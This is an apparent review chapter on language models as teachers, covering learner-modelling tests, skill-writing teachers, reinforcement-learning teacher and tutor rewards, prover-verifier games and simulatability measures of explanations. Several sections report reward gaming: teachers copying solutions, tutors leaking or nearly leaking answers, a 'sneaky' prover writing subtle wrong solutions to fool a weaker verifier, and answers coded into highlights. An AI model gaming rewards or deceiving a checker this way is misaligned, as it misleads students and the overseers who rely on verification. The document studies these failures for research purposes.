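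A teacher could also choose D–E by a much simpler rule that ignores the learner, which is to reveal the connection between the two points with the highest combined reward. If the learner had taken B, D, E, for 5 points, a teacher following this rule would still reveal D–E, which the learner had just used. The ideal teacher would reveal the connection from the start to A, or the one from A to D, because the learner must lack at least one of them.

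Harootonian and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 20 such graphs and their mirror images. For most models, the ideal teacher's formula fitted their choices better than the simple reward rule did. It also fitted better than a formula that accounted for what the learner might know but not for the learner having chosen the best route it knew. Under that formula, the learner could have known D–E and not used it.

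People's teaching strategies vary more than the language models' do. *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* describes how reasoning about a learner's knowledge works well but takes effort, and people can fall back on simple rules. In the human version of the network task, some participants scored close to the ideal teacher and others did about as well as the simple rules would. Most of the language models scored in the higher range.

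During 15 practice problems, Harootonian and colleagues asked some human and model teachers to mark three connections that the learner probably didn't know, and then choose one to reveal. People who practised this way taught better afterwards, when they no longer had to mark connections. The models mostly marked sensible connections, but their later choices did not consistently improve. Some models did worse, especially when they had been asked to mark the connections with the largest rewards instead.

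Many of the models were already close to the ideal, so they had little room to improve. Even so, a model can evidently list reasonably well what a learner doesn't know without explaining any better as a result. This matters for developers who hope to improve a tutor by telling it to consider the student first.

Harootonian and colleagues also warn that a good fit doesn't prove that a model reasons about the learner. The model might have learned a shortcut that links paths and rewards to good choices. They suggest testing models on graphs where such shortcuts fail, or with learners that don't plan as expected.

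### Adapting examples to a misconception

Real students can have false beliefs as well as gaps in their knowledge. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024) gives an example from fractions. A student who learns to keep the denominator when adding 1/5 and 2/5 may also keep it when multiplying them, and answer 2/5 instead of 2/25. Another student might make the opposite mistake and add both numerators and denominators, so that 1/2 + 1/4 becomes 2/6. The two students need different examples, but a teacher can tell them apart only by their answers.

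Ross and Andreas built a test called ADAPT, in which a teacher chooses one example at a time for a student whose misconception it doesn't know. The student guesses the answer, then sees the correct one. The simulated students are small programs that assign a probability to each possible rule and update it using Bayes' theorem:

belief in a rule after an example ∝ belief before × probability of the example's answer under that rule

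Suppose a student gives the correct rule for multiplying fractions a probability of 0.1 and the mistaken one 0.9. It then sees that 1/5 × 2/5 = 2/25. If the correct rule makes this answer 95% likely and the mistaken one makes it 5% likely, the student's belief in the correct rule rises to

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68.

An addition problem would leave the belief at 0.1, because both rules give the same answer for addition. The student would get it right and learn nothing about multiplication.

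Ross and Andreas also built ATOM, a teacher designed for these students. It first finds the type of student that would have been most likely to give the answers so far:

estimated type = the type that maximises Σ log P(student's answer | earlier examples, type)

ATOM then works out how each possible next example would change the beliefs of that type of student, and chooses the one that would make the student most confident in the correct rule.

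With simulated students, ATOM taught almost as efficiently as a version that knew the student's type from the start. GPT-4 did better than choosing examples at random, but worse than both ATOM and a program that made one random guess about the student's type and kept to it. Even when told the student's type, GPT-4 chose less useful examples than ATOM and taught less efficiently, so inferring the misconception was only part of its difficulty.

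GPT-4 was often wrong about the student's type. In a mathematical function task with two student types, it identified the right one 64.2% of the time after 10 examples but only 53.5% after 40. By then, the student had usually learned the rule, so its latest answers showed little of its original mistake. Ross and Andreas concluded that GPT-4 gave too much weight to recent answers.

The comparison on simulated students favours ATOM, because its equations describe exactly how those students learn. Ross and Andreas also tested human participants, who received a false hint about the function, to create a misconception, and ten minutes with a teacher. ATOM identified the misconception 71.3% of the time and GPT-4 52.6%, but people learned about equally well from both, and better than from random examples. One possible reason is that GPT-4 usually began with small numbers, which people may find easier,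 while ATOM began with large ones, which rule out more hypotheses. GPT-4 seems to have made up for its poorer estimates of individual students by choosing examples that are easier for people in general.

Later work also found that models often make little use of information about a student. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, took 75 situations from an algebra tutoring program and removed one kind of information at a time from the prompt, such as the student's mistakes or the skills involved. They tested whether the meaning of the advice from Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and GPT-4o changed by more than chance. Only one of the 15 comparisons was significant (Llama3-70B without the student's mistakes), which could easily be a coincidence given how many there were. The method might miss a small but important change in wording, and all three models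 are now old.

### Testing the student before teaching it

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of tutoring research, classifies studies by whether the tutor keeps an explicit model of the learner, whether that model affects its teaching, and whether researchers measured the outcome. *Teaching the Harness* (Liu and Wu, 2026) meets all three criteria, with recent language models as teacher and student. The main student, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, carries out tasks such as renaming files or restocking an inventory. Its harness, the software that gives a model its tools, limits it to ten rounds of actions. The teacher, Claude Sonnet 5, writes short procedures called skills, which the harness adds to the student's prompt.

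The teacher records what the student gets right and wrong, along with hypotheses about why it fails. It then tests a hypothesis by varying one feature of a task. If the student runs out of actions when restocking a large inventory, for example, the teacher can ask for inventories of different sizes and see where the failures begin. It writes skills to address the problem, and a program tests each skill on up to four tasks:

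measured benefit = average of (success with the skill − success without it)

This is the same subtraction as in expected utility, but it uses the student's real performance instead of the teacher's prediction. The program keeps a skill only if the benefit is positive. An ordinary teacher also saw the student's failures and had its skills tested in the same way, but it had no explicit model of the student and couldn't run experiments. These are the average success rates on new tasks over four runs:

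| Tasks | Untaught | Ordinary teacher | Teacher with a model of the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal commands | 53.1 | 62.5 | 71.9 |
| Restocking an inventory | 70.8 | 76.0 | 86.5 |
| Arithmetic | 80.2 | 86.5 | 84.4 |
| Python programming | 92.7 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| Chains of file operations | 78.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 |
| All tasks | 75.0 | 81.0 | 86.5 |

The teacher with a model of the student did better in all four runs, by 0.8 to 10 points. It helped most on terminal and inventory tasks, where the student could know what to do and still run out of actions or miss a file. It had no advantage in arithmetic, where the student mainly needed the right formula.

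In the clearest case, which used smaller models, Qwen3-14B taught Qwen3-8B. The student could restock an inventory of two items but failed with five or more. The teacher wrote a skill that had the student start by requesting all stock levels at once. The ordinary teacher's skill told the student to inspect the items one by one, which is reasonable advice for a student with plenty of actions to spare. On the final inventory tasks, the student succeeded 91.7% of the time with the first teacher's skills, 0% with the ordinary teacher's, and 8.3% with no skills.

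Liu and Wu also ran the control missing from the 2023 experiment on tailored explanations. They had Claude Sonnet 5 teach DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash separately, then swapped the two students' skills. DeepSeek scored 79.2% without skills, 83.3% with Gemini's and 93.3% with its own, so most of its gain depended on skills written for it. Gemini scored 87.5% without skills, 90.0% with DeepSeek's and 93.3% with its own. When Liu and Wu used other ways of choosing which skills went into the prompt, DeepSeek's advantage from its own skills shrank to 4.2 points, which could be due to chance.

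Giving the teacher a false description of the student was worse than giving it no description. The teacher's description presented DeepSeek, the student, as a top model that hardly needed to worry about action limits in one case, and as a tiny model that needed detailed guidance in another. The teacher still saw the student's real attempts but could not revise the description. None of the 48 skills it wrote passed the test, and the student scored 75.0% and 79.2%, close to its score without teaching. The descriptions were deliberately extreme, so it is unclear how much harm a milder error would do.

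A teacher can also predict whether a student will fail without working out how best to help it. Without the experiments, the teacher predicted success and failure just as accurately, but the student scored 83.3% instead of 87.5%. The teacher may have predicted that a large inventory would make the student fail without identifying how large it had to be. The comparison of scores comes from single runs, and it does not show how much of the benefit came from reasoning about the student and how much from having more data about it.

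In a smaller test, the teacher's strength mattered surprisingly little. Success rose by 9.7 points when the student's own model wrote the skills. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote them from the same information, the student succeeded only one more time in 72 attempts than it had with the skills from its own model.

Choosing content to suit the student can also help when the student learns by fine-tuning. The teacher model used by He and colleagues, which lists the skills missing from a student's solutions, also wrote new problems that required those skills. Qwen2.5-3B scored 55.8% on MATH before training, 50.0% after training on the ordinary problems, and 59.4% after training on the new ones. It scored 56.4% when the new problems were instead modelled on questions chosen for their similarity to those it had failed.

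A student must still be able to use what the teacher gives it. In Liu and Wu's experiments, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded on 11.7% of tasks with or without teaching, and GPT-5.4 Mini rose only from 88.9% to 90.6% with either teacher. Students also could not be relied on to choose their own help. Qwen3-8B never selected a skill from a menu in 120 attempts, though its success rate rose by 15 points when the harness put the skills in its prompt. Qwen2.5-7B, however, gained 8.3 points when it chose for itself and lost 14.2 when the harness gave it every skill at once.

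## Training a teacher on how well its student follows

Most of the teachers described so far had learned to solve problems, and their explanations were a by-product. A developer can instead use reinforcement learning to train a teacher to explain, with a reward that depends on how a student or another weaker reader responds. In 2025 a small teacher trained this way produced better training material than a far larger model that had learned to solve problems. But a teacher can earn such rewards without teaching well, most obviously by giving away the answer.

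### A teacher that starts with the solution

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for correct answers. A model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from, and one that does may write reasoning that a student can't follow. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) describes a teacher, developed at the Japanese company Sakana AI, that avoids the first difficulty because it is given both the question and its solution. It only has to write the explanation that connects them.

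A program then puts the explanation where the student's own reasoning would go, between the question and the solution. The student's weights stay fixed, and the program records the probability the student gives to each token of this text. The teacher's reward depends on these probabilities, so the program can score and compare even poor explanations. The solution comes from the dataset, so the reward is tied to the task, unlike a reward for making the teacher's own answers predictable.

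### The two parts of the reward

The first part measures how well the student can predict the solution after reading the explanation:

understanding = average log P(solution token) + α × lowest log P(solution token)

The second part measures how far the explanation departs from what the student would have predicted. At each token of the explanation, the program computes the KL divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's. Both models have the question and the explanation so far, but only the teacher has the solution.

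implausibility = average KL + α × largest KL

reward = understanding − λ × implausibility

Cetin and colleagues set λ to 3 and α to 0.01, which made the components roughly equal in size at the start of training.

Take the problem about Natalia, who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. Suppose the solution is "She sold 72 clips". One explanation repeats that sentence, and the other builds up to it. The probabilities behind these figures are invented, and the logarithms are natural:

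| | "She sold 72 clips" | "Half of 48 is 24, and 48 + 24 = 72" |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of solution tokens | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Lowest log-probability of a solution token | −0.01 | −0.20 |
| Average KL per explanation token | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| Largest KL | 3.90 | 0.30 |
| Reward | −3.28 | −0.41 |

Repeating the solution makes the student give it a probability close to 1, because language models readily repeat what they have just read. If explanations were scored on understanding alone, the repetition would score higher than the second explanation. But nothing before "72" in the repetition leads to that number. The teacher, which has the solution, gives "72" a probability close to 1, while the student gives it only 0.02, so the KL divergence at that token is about 3.9. In the second explanation, "72" follows "48 + 24 =", so the student gives it a high probability too.

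The averages make long and short texts comparable. Summing the KL divergences instead would make every extra step lower the reward, so the teacher would learn to skip steps. But in a solution with 200 tokens of routine wording, an average can hide one crucial number to which the student still assigns a low probability. The minimum picks out that number, and the maximum does the same for an unexplained leap in the explanation. Without the maximum, a teacher could pad the text with easy sentences until the leap hardly affected the average.

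*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) derives a reward of the same two-part form from probability theory:

log P(correct answer | question, explanation) − log (teacher's probability of the explanation / student's probability of it)

Only the teacher's probability is conditioned on the answer. A teacher that maximises the average of this quantity writes the explanations that the student would write when it gets the answer right. The derivation gives some theoretical support to Cetin and colleagues' reward, but not to its weight of 3 or its minimum and maximum terms, which they justify by experiment.

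### Results for students of the trained teacher

The teacher was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. It was trained on problems drawn from a set of about 17,000 in mathematics and coding. It wrote 64 explanations for each problem drawn, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Cetin and colleagues then fine-tuned new students on the teacher's explanations. They compared these students with others trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces for the same problems, after another model had tidied up the traces. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, a 500-problem version of MATH, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

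| Student | Problems used | Before training | R1's processed traces | 7B teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 | 39.17 | 42.37 | 47.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17,000 | 39.17 | 46.60 | 49.50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1,000 | 53.23 | 65.60 | 71.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | 53.23 | 71.47 | 73.23 |

The Qwen2.5 models date from 2024, the three benchmarks are no newer, and current models score far higher. The small teacher's lead is also less secure in the last row than in the others. Its 32-billion-parameter student solved one more of the 30 AIME 2024 problems than the other 32B student, and that one problem accounts for 1.1 points of the 1.8-point lead. On a set of programming problems, the two 32B students were about equal, and the small teacher's 7B student did slightly worse than the one trained on R1's traces.

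The small teacher also depended partly on R1. Cetin and colleagues briefly fine-tuned it on R1's traces before reinforcement learning to teach it the format, and the student that scored its explanations had also been trained on R1's traces. The result is therefore better described as the new reward improving on R1's material than as a 7B model succeeding without it.

Another experiment better isolates the effect of the reward. Before any reinforcement learning, the teacher wrote 16 explanations for each problem. Cetin and colleagues ranked them by reward and trained 16 students, one on all the top-ranked explanations, one on all those ranked second, and so on. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations did better, with a correlation above 0.89. The top-ranked explanations gave about 90% of the improvement that R1's processed traces did. The same model wrote all the explanations, so the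 differences can't come from the teacher's size or training.

The teacher could also explain a kind of problem it hadn't trained on. In the countdown game, a player combines a few numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Cetin and colleagues gave the teacher 16,000 of these problems with their solutions, and students trained on its explanations did better than a model trained directly on the game by reinforcement learning. That model learned only from whether its answers were right, though, while the explanations came with full solutions. A comparison with a student trained on the solutions alone would have shown how much the explanations added.

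### Removing parts of the reward

When Cetin and colleagues removed the KL part, the teacher learned to copy the solution into its explanation, as the Natalia example suggests. Its 7B student averaged 34.10, about 5 points lower than before any training. When they removed only the minimum and maximum terms, the student averaged 47.43, but the explanations grew to almost twice the length of R1's traces, with repeated checks of the same result. With the full reward, the explanations were 39% longer than R1's traces.

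A bad explanation can still earn a high full reward. In the four-token repetition, the leap to "72" lowers the teacher's reward by about 3 points. In a 1,000-token explanation that is otherwise easy to predict, the same leap would lower it by only about 0.13, nearly all of it from the maximum term. A teacher could therefore write a page of familiar reasoning, state the right result without deriving it, and lose very little reward. The formula also includes no test of whether the steps are true. The students' higher scores don't rule out false steps, since students have also improved after training on traces that contain them.

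The KL part can also discourage good teaching. If a problem depends on a theorem the student doesn't know, the sentence introducing the theorem will be hard for the student to predict, and the teacher loses reward for including it. This helps keep explanations at a level the student can follow, but it also favours methods the student already partly knows.

Luo and colleagues, whose model rewrites R1's traces for a student, use a similar KL measure, but they give a rewritten trace no reward if another language model finds an abandoned attempt in it or if the trace mentions that it is a rewrite. They also compare the student's answer probabilities after the new trace with those after the original, to keep the rewrite from losing whatever led to the answer. These checks remove some kinds of bad text, but a coherent false argument could pass all of them.

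### Tutors rewarded for the student's success

A tutor's reward can depend on what the student does after their conversation. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to tutor a simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B, on mathematics problems. After each conversation, the student tried the problem several times. Another language model checked for leaked answers and unhelpful tutoring.

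reward = share of correct attempts − λ if any check fails

The table shows how much the conversations raised the student's success rate, in percentage points, and the percentage of conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution. A different model judged the leaks in this final test.

| Tutor | Rise in success rate | Leaked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 11.3 | 29.3 |
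| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5 |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 |
| Trained on the checks alone | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a commercial tutoring model | 4.3 | 0.9 |

With no penalty for leaking the answer, the tutor learned to tell it to the student. A penalty of 0.5 removed most of the leaks and reduced the student's improvement by only about 5 points, so the tutor could help in other ways. When the reward came only from the checks on manners and method, the tutor learned to satisfy them and rarely leaked anything, but its student improved less than the untrained tutor's did.

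The penalty depends on the judge recognising a leak, and a tutor can almost give away the answer without stating it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that tutors with a low penalty sometimes asked questions such as "2+3=?" when only the final sum remained. The student also attempted the same problem it had just discussed, with the conversation still in its prompt, so the reward measures help with one problem, as in the intervention experiments, rather than anything the student could use later. The researchers note that a delayed test on other problems would be better evidence of learning, and that they used only one simulated student and no real ones.

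In *Sherpa*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added variety to the simulated students. They used seven versions of Qwen3-1.7B, six of which accepted only one style of teaching. For example, one required the tutor to point out the error in its latest attempt, and another required a comparison between two plausible approaches. If a message was in the wrong style or revealed the final answer, a program blocked it before it reached the student and returned a fixed reply explaining the problem. The reward was the student's success rate after the conversation minus its success rate without help.

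The tutor, Qwen3-8B, was trained with four of the seven versions. Its students solved 69.0% of the test problems, compared with 36% without help, 48.6% with the untrained tutor, and 52.7% with a tutor trained by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' method. With the three versions not used in training, its students solved 65.1%, compared with 49.1% for that method.

Part of this advantage must come from getting messages past the filter, which the other tutors had never practised. The tutor could also learn fairly directly from the fixed replies what the student wanted, and real students are seldom so clear. But even the student that accepted any style solved 76.2% of the problems with this tutor, compared with 63.1% with a tutor trained only on students of that kind. Practice with demanding students therefore seems to have improved the teaching itself. People also preferred the trained tutor to the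 untrained one in 79.6% of comparisons, though this measures how good the teaching looked to them.

The rule against leaks in Xu and colleagues' experiment covers only the final answer, so a tutor may work through every step but the last. They chose this narrow rule because broader judgments can penalise legitimate help, such as an intermediate calculation. But the rule doesn't establish how much of the reasoning the student did.

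### Solutions that a weaker model can check

A weaker reader may only need to judge whether a solution is right, not learn to produce one. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (July 2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI made an early attempt to train for this, using a small model's judgement as part of the reward. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. As this training went on, people given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

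Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model, called the prover, against a much smaller verifier that estimates whether a solution is correct. The prover gets one of two instructions. In its "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, it earns one for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. The researchers then retrain the verifier to tell the two kinds of solution apart and repeat the process for several rounds. The ideal result has two properties:

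- Completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those written to fool it.

Without the sneaky role, a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier can learn to produce text that the verifier overrates. When Kirchner and colleagues tried this simpler reward, the prover's accuracy could fall below 20% while the verifier still rated its solutions as convincing. Retraining the verifier on these solutions usually made it harder to fool, but a pilot study, which the researchers warn had design flaws, found no significant improvement in how well people could judge the solutions.

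With the two-role game, the helpful prover became more accurate, and its solutions stayed about as easy for people to judge as before training. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and people caught fewer of them, according to the same flawed pilot. The game worked when the verifier's training compute was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's. A verifier ten times smaller than that range made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read.

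The helpful prover never became as accurate as the model trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of the helpful prover at about 60% and that of the other model at about 80%. They try to avoid the loss by splitting the job between two models, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. One learns to solve problems, and the other, the translator, rewrites each solution for the verifier while keeping its answer. On school mathematics, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained in the older way.

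Kim and Lee used Llama 2, a model from 2023, and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also point out that the single model could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its low score. The translation is also a post-hoc explanation, so it can show that an answer is right without showing how the solver found it.

That is enough for checking an answer, but not for predicting what the model will do next. Kirchner and colleagues likewise distinguish verifying a solution from explaining how it was reached. Their method also needs correct answers during training, which limits it to problems that someone can already grade.

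Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, test a trace differently, by whether a weaker model can finish it. They cut traces from 12 reasoning models at many points and had Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B continue from each cut. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate reasoning model, ranked eleventh by how often the weak models reached the right answer from its traces. But accuracy only weakly predicted this ranking, since Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, also among the four most accurate, ranked first and third.

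A trace that stated the answer in its first sentence would do very well on this test. Roytburg and colleagues therefore also measure where the weak model first succeeds in each trace and how evenly those points are spread along the traces. Models that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other. The researchers didn't train a model on either measure, but a developer who did would need something like the second to discourage traces that reveal the answer early.

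### Teachers that continue a student's work

A teacher that can easily solve a problem from the start may still do badly when it has to take over from a student. This matters in on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores text that the student wrote. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) trained a teacher for this situation. They cut off a student's solutions at various points and had the teacher, Qwen3-4B, continue without changing what the student had written. The teacher earned a reward if the final answer was correct. The table gives the accuracy of three versions of the teacher on eight sets of mathematics problems.

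| Teacher | Solving from the start | Continuing the student's work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.80 | 53.66 | 4.14 |
| Trained from the question | 61.60 | 54.15 | 7.45 |
| Trained from the student's partial work | 60.20 | 56.70 | 3.50 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the teacher better at solving problems but hardly any better at continuing the student's work, and it didn't help the student. After on-policy distillation, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 39.96% with the original teacher, 39.37% with the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and 41.26% with the one trained on partial work.

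Ma and colleagues got higher scores by also letting the teacher write parts of the student's solutions during training. The teacher took over when it was about to write a word that signals second thoughts and the student was not. With these takeovers, the student averaged 45.35% with the ordinarily trained teacher and 47.65% with the specially prepared one. The special preparation therefore adds about 2 points, an advantage that appeared in all three repetitions of the experiment. Most of the paper's headline improvement of 8.28 points over standard on-policy distillation comes from the takeovers, which help with any of the three teachers.

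*Meet Students Where They Are* (2026), which trains teachers in much the same way, explains why a reward for the final answer can improve the scores of single tokens. Training makes successful continuations more likely, which changes the teacher's probabilities at every token along the way, and the student later learns from those probabilities.

According to the paper, the reward also lets the teacher abandon a mistaken line of reasoning, which is good teaching if the student's approach can't work. But the teacher earns the same reward for dropping a sound but unfamiliar approach and starting again in its own way, and a student that learns from this may learn to give up on good ideas. The reward depends only on whether the teacher can finish from where the student stopped, not on the student's response. A 4B teacher might finish with steps that a 1.7B student can't reproduce.

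In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the teacher's preparation also helped a different student. They reused the teacher that had practised on the 1.7B model's partial work to train a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The smaller model averaged 30.80%, compared with 29.64% under the best other method.

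## Testing explanations by training a student to imitate the teacher

In most of the experiments so far, researchers scored the student on how many answers it got right. Someone who wants to predict a model's answers, including its mistakes, needs a different test. Pruthi and colleagues (posted 2020, published 2022) train a student to give the same answers as the teacher and measure how much the teacher's explanations help. They found that good explanations help mostly when the student has few examples to learn from. Their explanations are highlighted words rather than written reasoning, because they wanted to compare programs that identify the words behind a model's decision.

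### Learning from past decisions

In their admissions example, suppose each past decision comes with the committee's reason for it. If the reasons are informative, a future applicant who studies them should get better at predicting later decisions. A reason like "we received far too many applications" wouldn't help, because it could accompany any rejection. A reason that only restated the decision wouldn't help either.

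To turn this into an experiment, the researchers train two students on the same inputs and the same teacher's answers, and give one of them the explanations as well. Both students then answer new inputs, x₁ to x_N, with no explanations:

simulation accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[student's answer to xᵢ = teacher's answer to xᵢ]

The term in brackets is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. The simulation gain is the difference between the two students' accuracies.

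The student is trained and tested on the teacher's answers, whether or not they are correct. A student of the bank's loan model would train on the model's decisions, and highlighting "self-employed" in the past rejections should help it find the pattern behind them. Without the highlighting, a student with only a few dozen decisions to study might settle on something else that the rejected applicants happened to share, though it would probably find the right pattern if it had many thousands.

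### Why the student gets no explanations in the test

If the student could read an explanation for each test input, the teacher could encode its answer in the explanation. For example, a teacher classifying film reviews could highlight the first word of every review it considers positive and the second word of every review it considers negative. The student would soon learn this code and predict every answer without learning how the teacher judges reviews. The code doesn't help the student if the test reviews have no highlights. Honest explanations shown at test time cause a milder form of the same problem, because a good reason for an answer usually makes the answer easy to guess.

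Some researchers do provide explanations during the test, in some cases by putting them in a predictor's prompt. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, train a model that reads an explanation with every test input. They use it to screen explanations before a study with people, who would also see the explanations. *ConSim* (2025) withholds explanations during the test, as Pruthi and colleagues do, but its student learns from examples in a prompt instead of through training.

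Student models can also learn from many more examples than human participants can. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's answers, and found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. Pruthi and colleagues point out that those people learned from only 16 or 32 examples, while a model can learn from thousands.

### How a student learns from highlighted words

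Pruthi and colleagues mostly used BERT, an older Google language model that developers often fine-tune to classify text. Like other models of its kind, BERT has a mechanism called attention, which gives each word a weight that controls how much information the model takes from it. The weights add up to 1. One way to use an explanation is to push the student's attention towards the highlighted words:

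Loss = surprisal of the teacher's answer + λ × KL(highlights ‖ student's attention)

Here the highlights are a distribution that divides the weight equally among the highlighted words and gives almost none to the rest. In a review with two highlighted words, each gets 0.5. If the student gives each a weight of 0.1, the KL divergence is log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 2.3 bits. If the student gives each 0.4, the divergence falls to about 0.3 bits. Researchers call this method attention regularisation.

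The other way is to have the student predict the highlights as a second task, much as Hsieh and colleagues later did with written rationales:

Loss = surprisal of the teacher's answer + surprisal of the highlights

Both tasks use the same underlying network, so learning to find the important words can improve its answers.

Pruthi and colleagues started with human explanations, to check that students could learn from good explanations at all. They used an existing set of film reviews in which people had highlighted the passages that would make someone more or less likely to see the film. The table shows how often the student matched the human verdict on new reviews.

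| Training | 600 reviews | 900 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 75.5 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| Predicting highlights as a second task | 75.2 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Attention regularisation | 81.5 | 83.1 | 84.0 |

With attention regularisation, the student did slightly better after 600 reviews than after 1,200 without highlights. The gain shrank from 6 points to 2.9 as the number of reviews grew. The student's accuracy fell as the researchers randomly removed more highlights. The teachers in this experiment were people whose verdicts count as correct, so imitating them was the same as doing the task well.

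How the student uses an explanation can matter as much as the explanation. In a question-answering experiment, people linked phrases in a question to the matching phrases in a passage, such as "Mabel" to "Mabel Pines". A student trained on 500 examples without explanations scored 28.9 on a measure of word overlap with the right answer. Treating the linked phrases as plain highlights raised the score to 31.2, and training the student's attention to follow the links raised it to 37.3.

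### Ranking ways of finding the important words

Pruthi and colleagues then used a BERT classifier as the teacher, which judged 93.5% of film reviews correctly. They compared seven attribution methods, which score each word by its apparent contribution to the model's answer. LIME deletes words at random, measures how the answer changes and fits a simple model to the results. Gradient methods calculate how much the answer would change if a word's internal representation changed slightly. Integrated gradients adds up these calculations along a path from a blank input to the real one. The simplest method uses the teacher's attention weights as the scores.

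These methods give very different results. Of the tenth of words in a review that each method ranked highest, attention and integrated gradients shared only 24%, and attention and LIME shared 15%, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

The table shows simulation accuracy for two students, BERT and an LSTM (an older kind of network, used here without attention). The "coded" highlights mark the first tenth of the words if the teacher's answer is positive and the second tenth if it is negative.

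| Highlights | BERT, attention regularisation, 2,000 reviews | BERT, second task, 8,000 | LSTM, second task, 4,000 | LSTM, second task, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 94.9 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random | 92.4 | 94.5 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Coded | 88.3 | 93.8 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| LIME | 92.6 | 95.0 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6 | 95.2 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
| Attention | 95.2 | 96.6 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

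Attention did best in most comparisons, followed by integrated gradients and a related method called layer conductance. Attention also led with BERT's second task and was among the best methods for the LSTM, which suggests that its results weren't due only to any unfair advantage it had with attention regularisation.

A student that judged every review correctly would match this teacher about 93.5% of the time. The BERT student with highlights matched it 96.6% of the time, so it must have reproduced at least about half of the teacher's mistakes, assuming the teacher was equally accurate on these reviews. The corresponding student without highlights matched it 94.9% of the time, so on the same assumption it must have reproduced at least about a fifth. These results are better evidence of imitation than the experiment with human highlights could provide.

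The LSTM results after 4,000 reviews are harder to interpret. Random highlights raised the LSTM's accuracy by 4.7 points and coded ones by 6.3, more than LIME's did, although Pruthi and colleagues found neither rise statistically significant. Perhaps the second task helped this student regardless of the highlights. If so, random highlights would be the fairer baseline, and attention's advantage would shrink from 7 points to 2.3.

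Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, found a similar ranking of methods in translation, with attention among the best and integrated gradients less useful. But their student also receives the teacher's word scores during testing. The researchers calculate those scores from a finished translation, so the scores could reveal something about the text the student has to produce.

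### Adjusting for explanations that give away the answer

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) let the student read explanations during the test, then try to correct for leakage. The student, a T5 model, learns to predict another model's answers from the question and a written explanation. During training, the researchers sometimes remove the question or the explanation so that the student can also predict from either alone.

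If T5 gets the teacher's answer right from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. For every test case, the researchers also compare T5's prediction from the question and explanation together with its prediction from the question alone. They average the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking cases and give the two averages equal weight:

adjusted score = ½ × (average gain in leaking cases) + ½ × (average gain in other cases)

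Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy on their cases by 20 points, while the other 20 lower it by 5. The ordinary simulation gain is

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (−5) = 15 points.

The adjusted score is (20 − 5)/2 = 7.5 points, because the harm from the smaller group now has the same weight as the help from the larger one.

Hase and colleagues don't treat leakage as a fault in itself. By their measure, about 85% of the human explanations for CommonsenseQA leaked, as did about 97% of those for a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Adjusting for leakage can still reverse a ranking. On CommonsenseQA, T5 predicted 92.31% of the answers with one model's explanations and 90.11% with human explanations, but after the adjustment the model's explanations scored −1.31 and the human explanations scored 14.73. The best model's adjusted score was 10.32.

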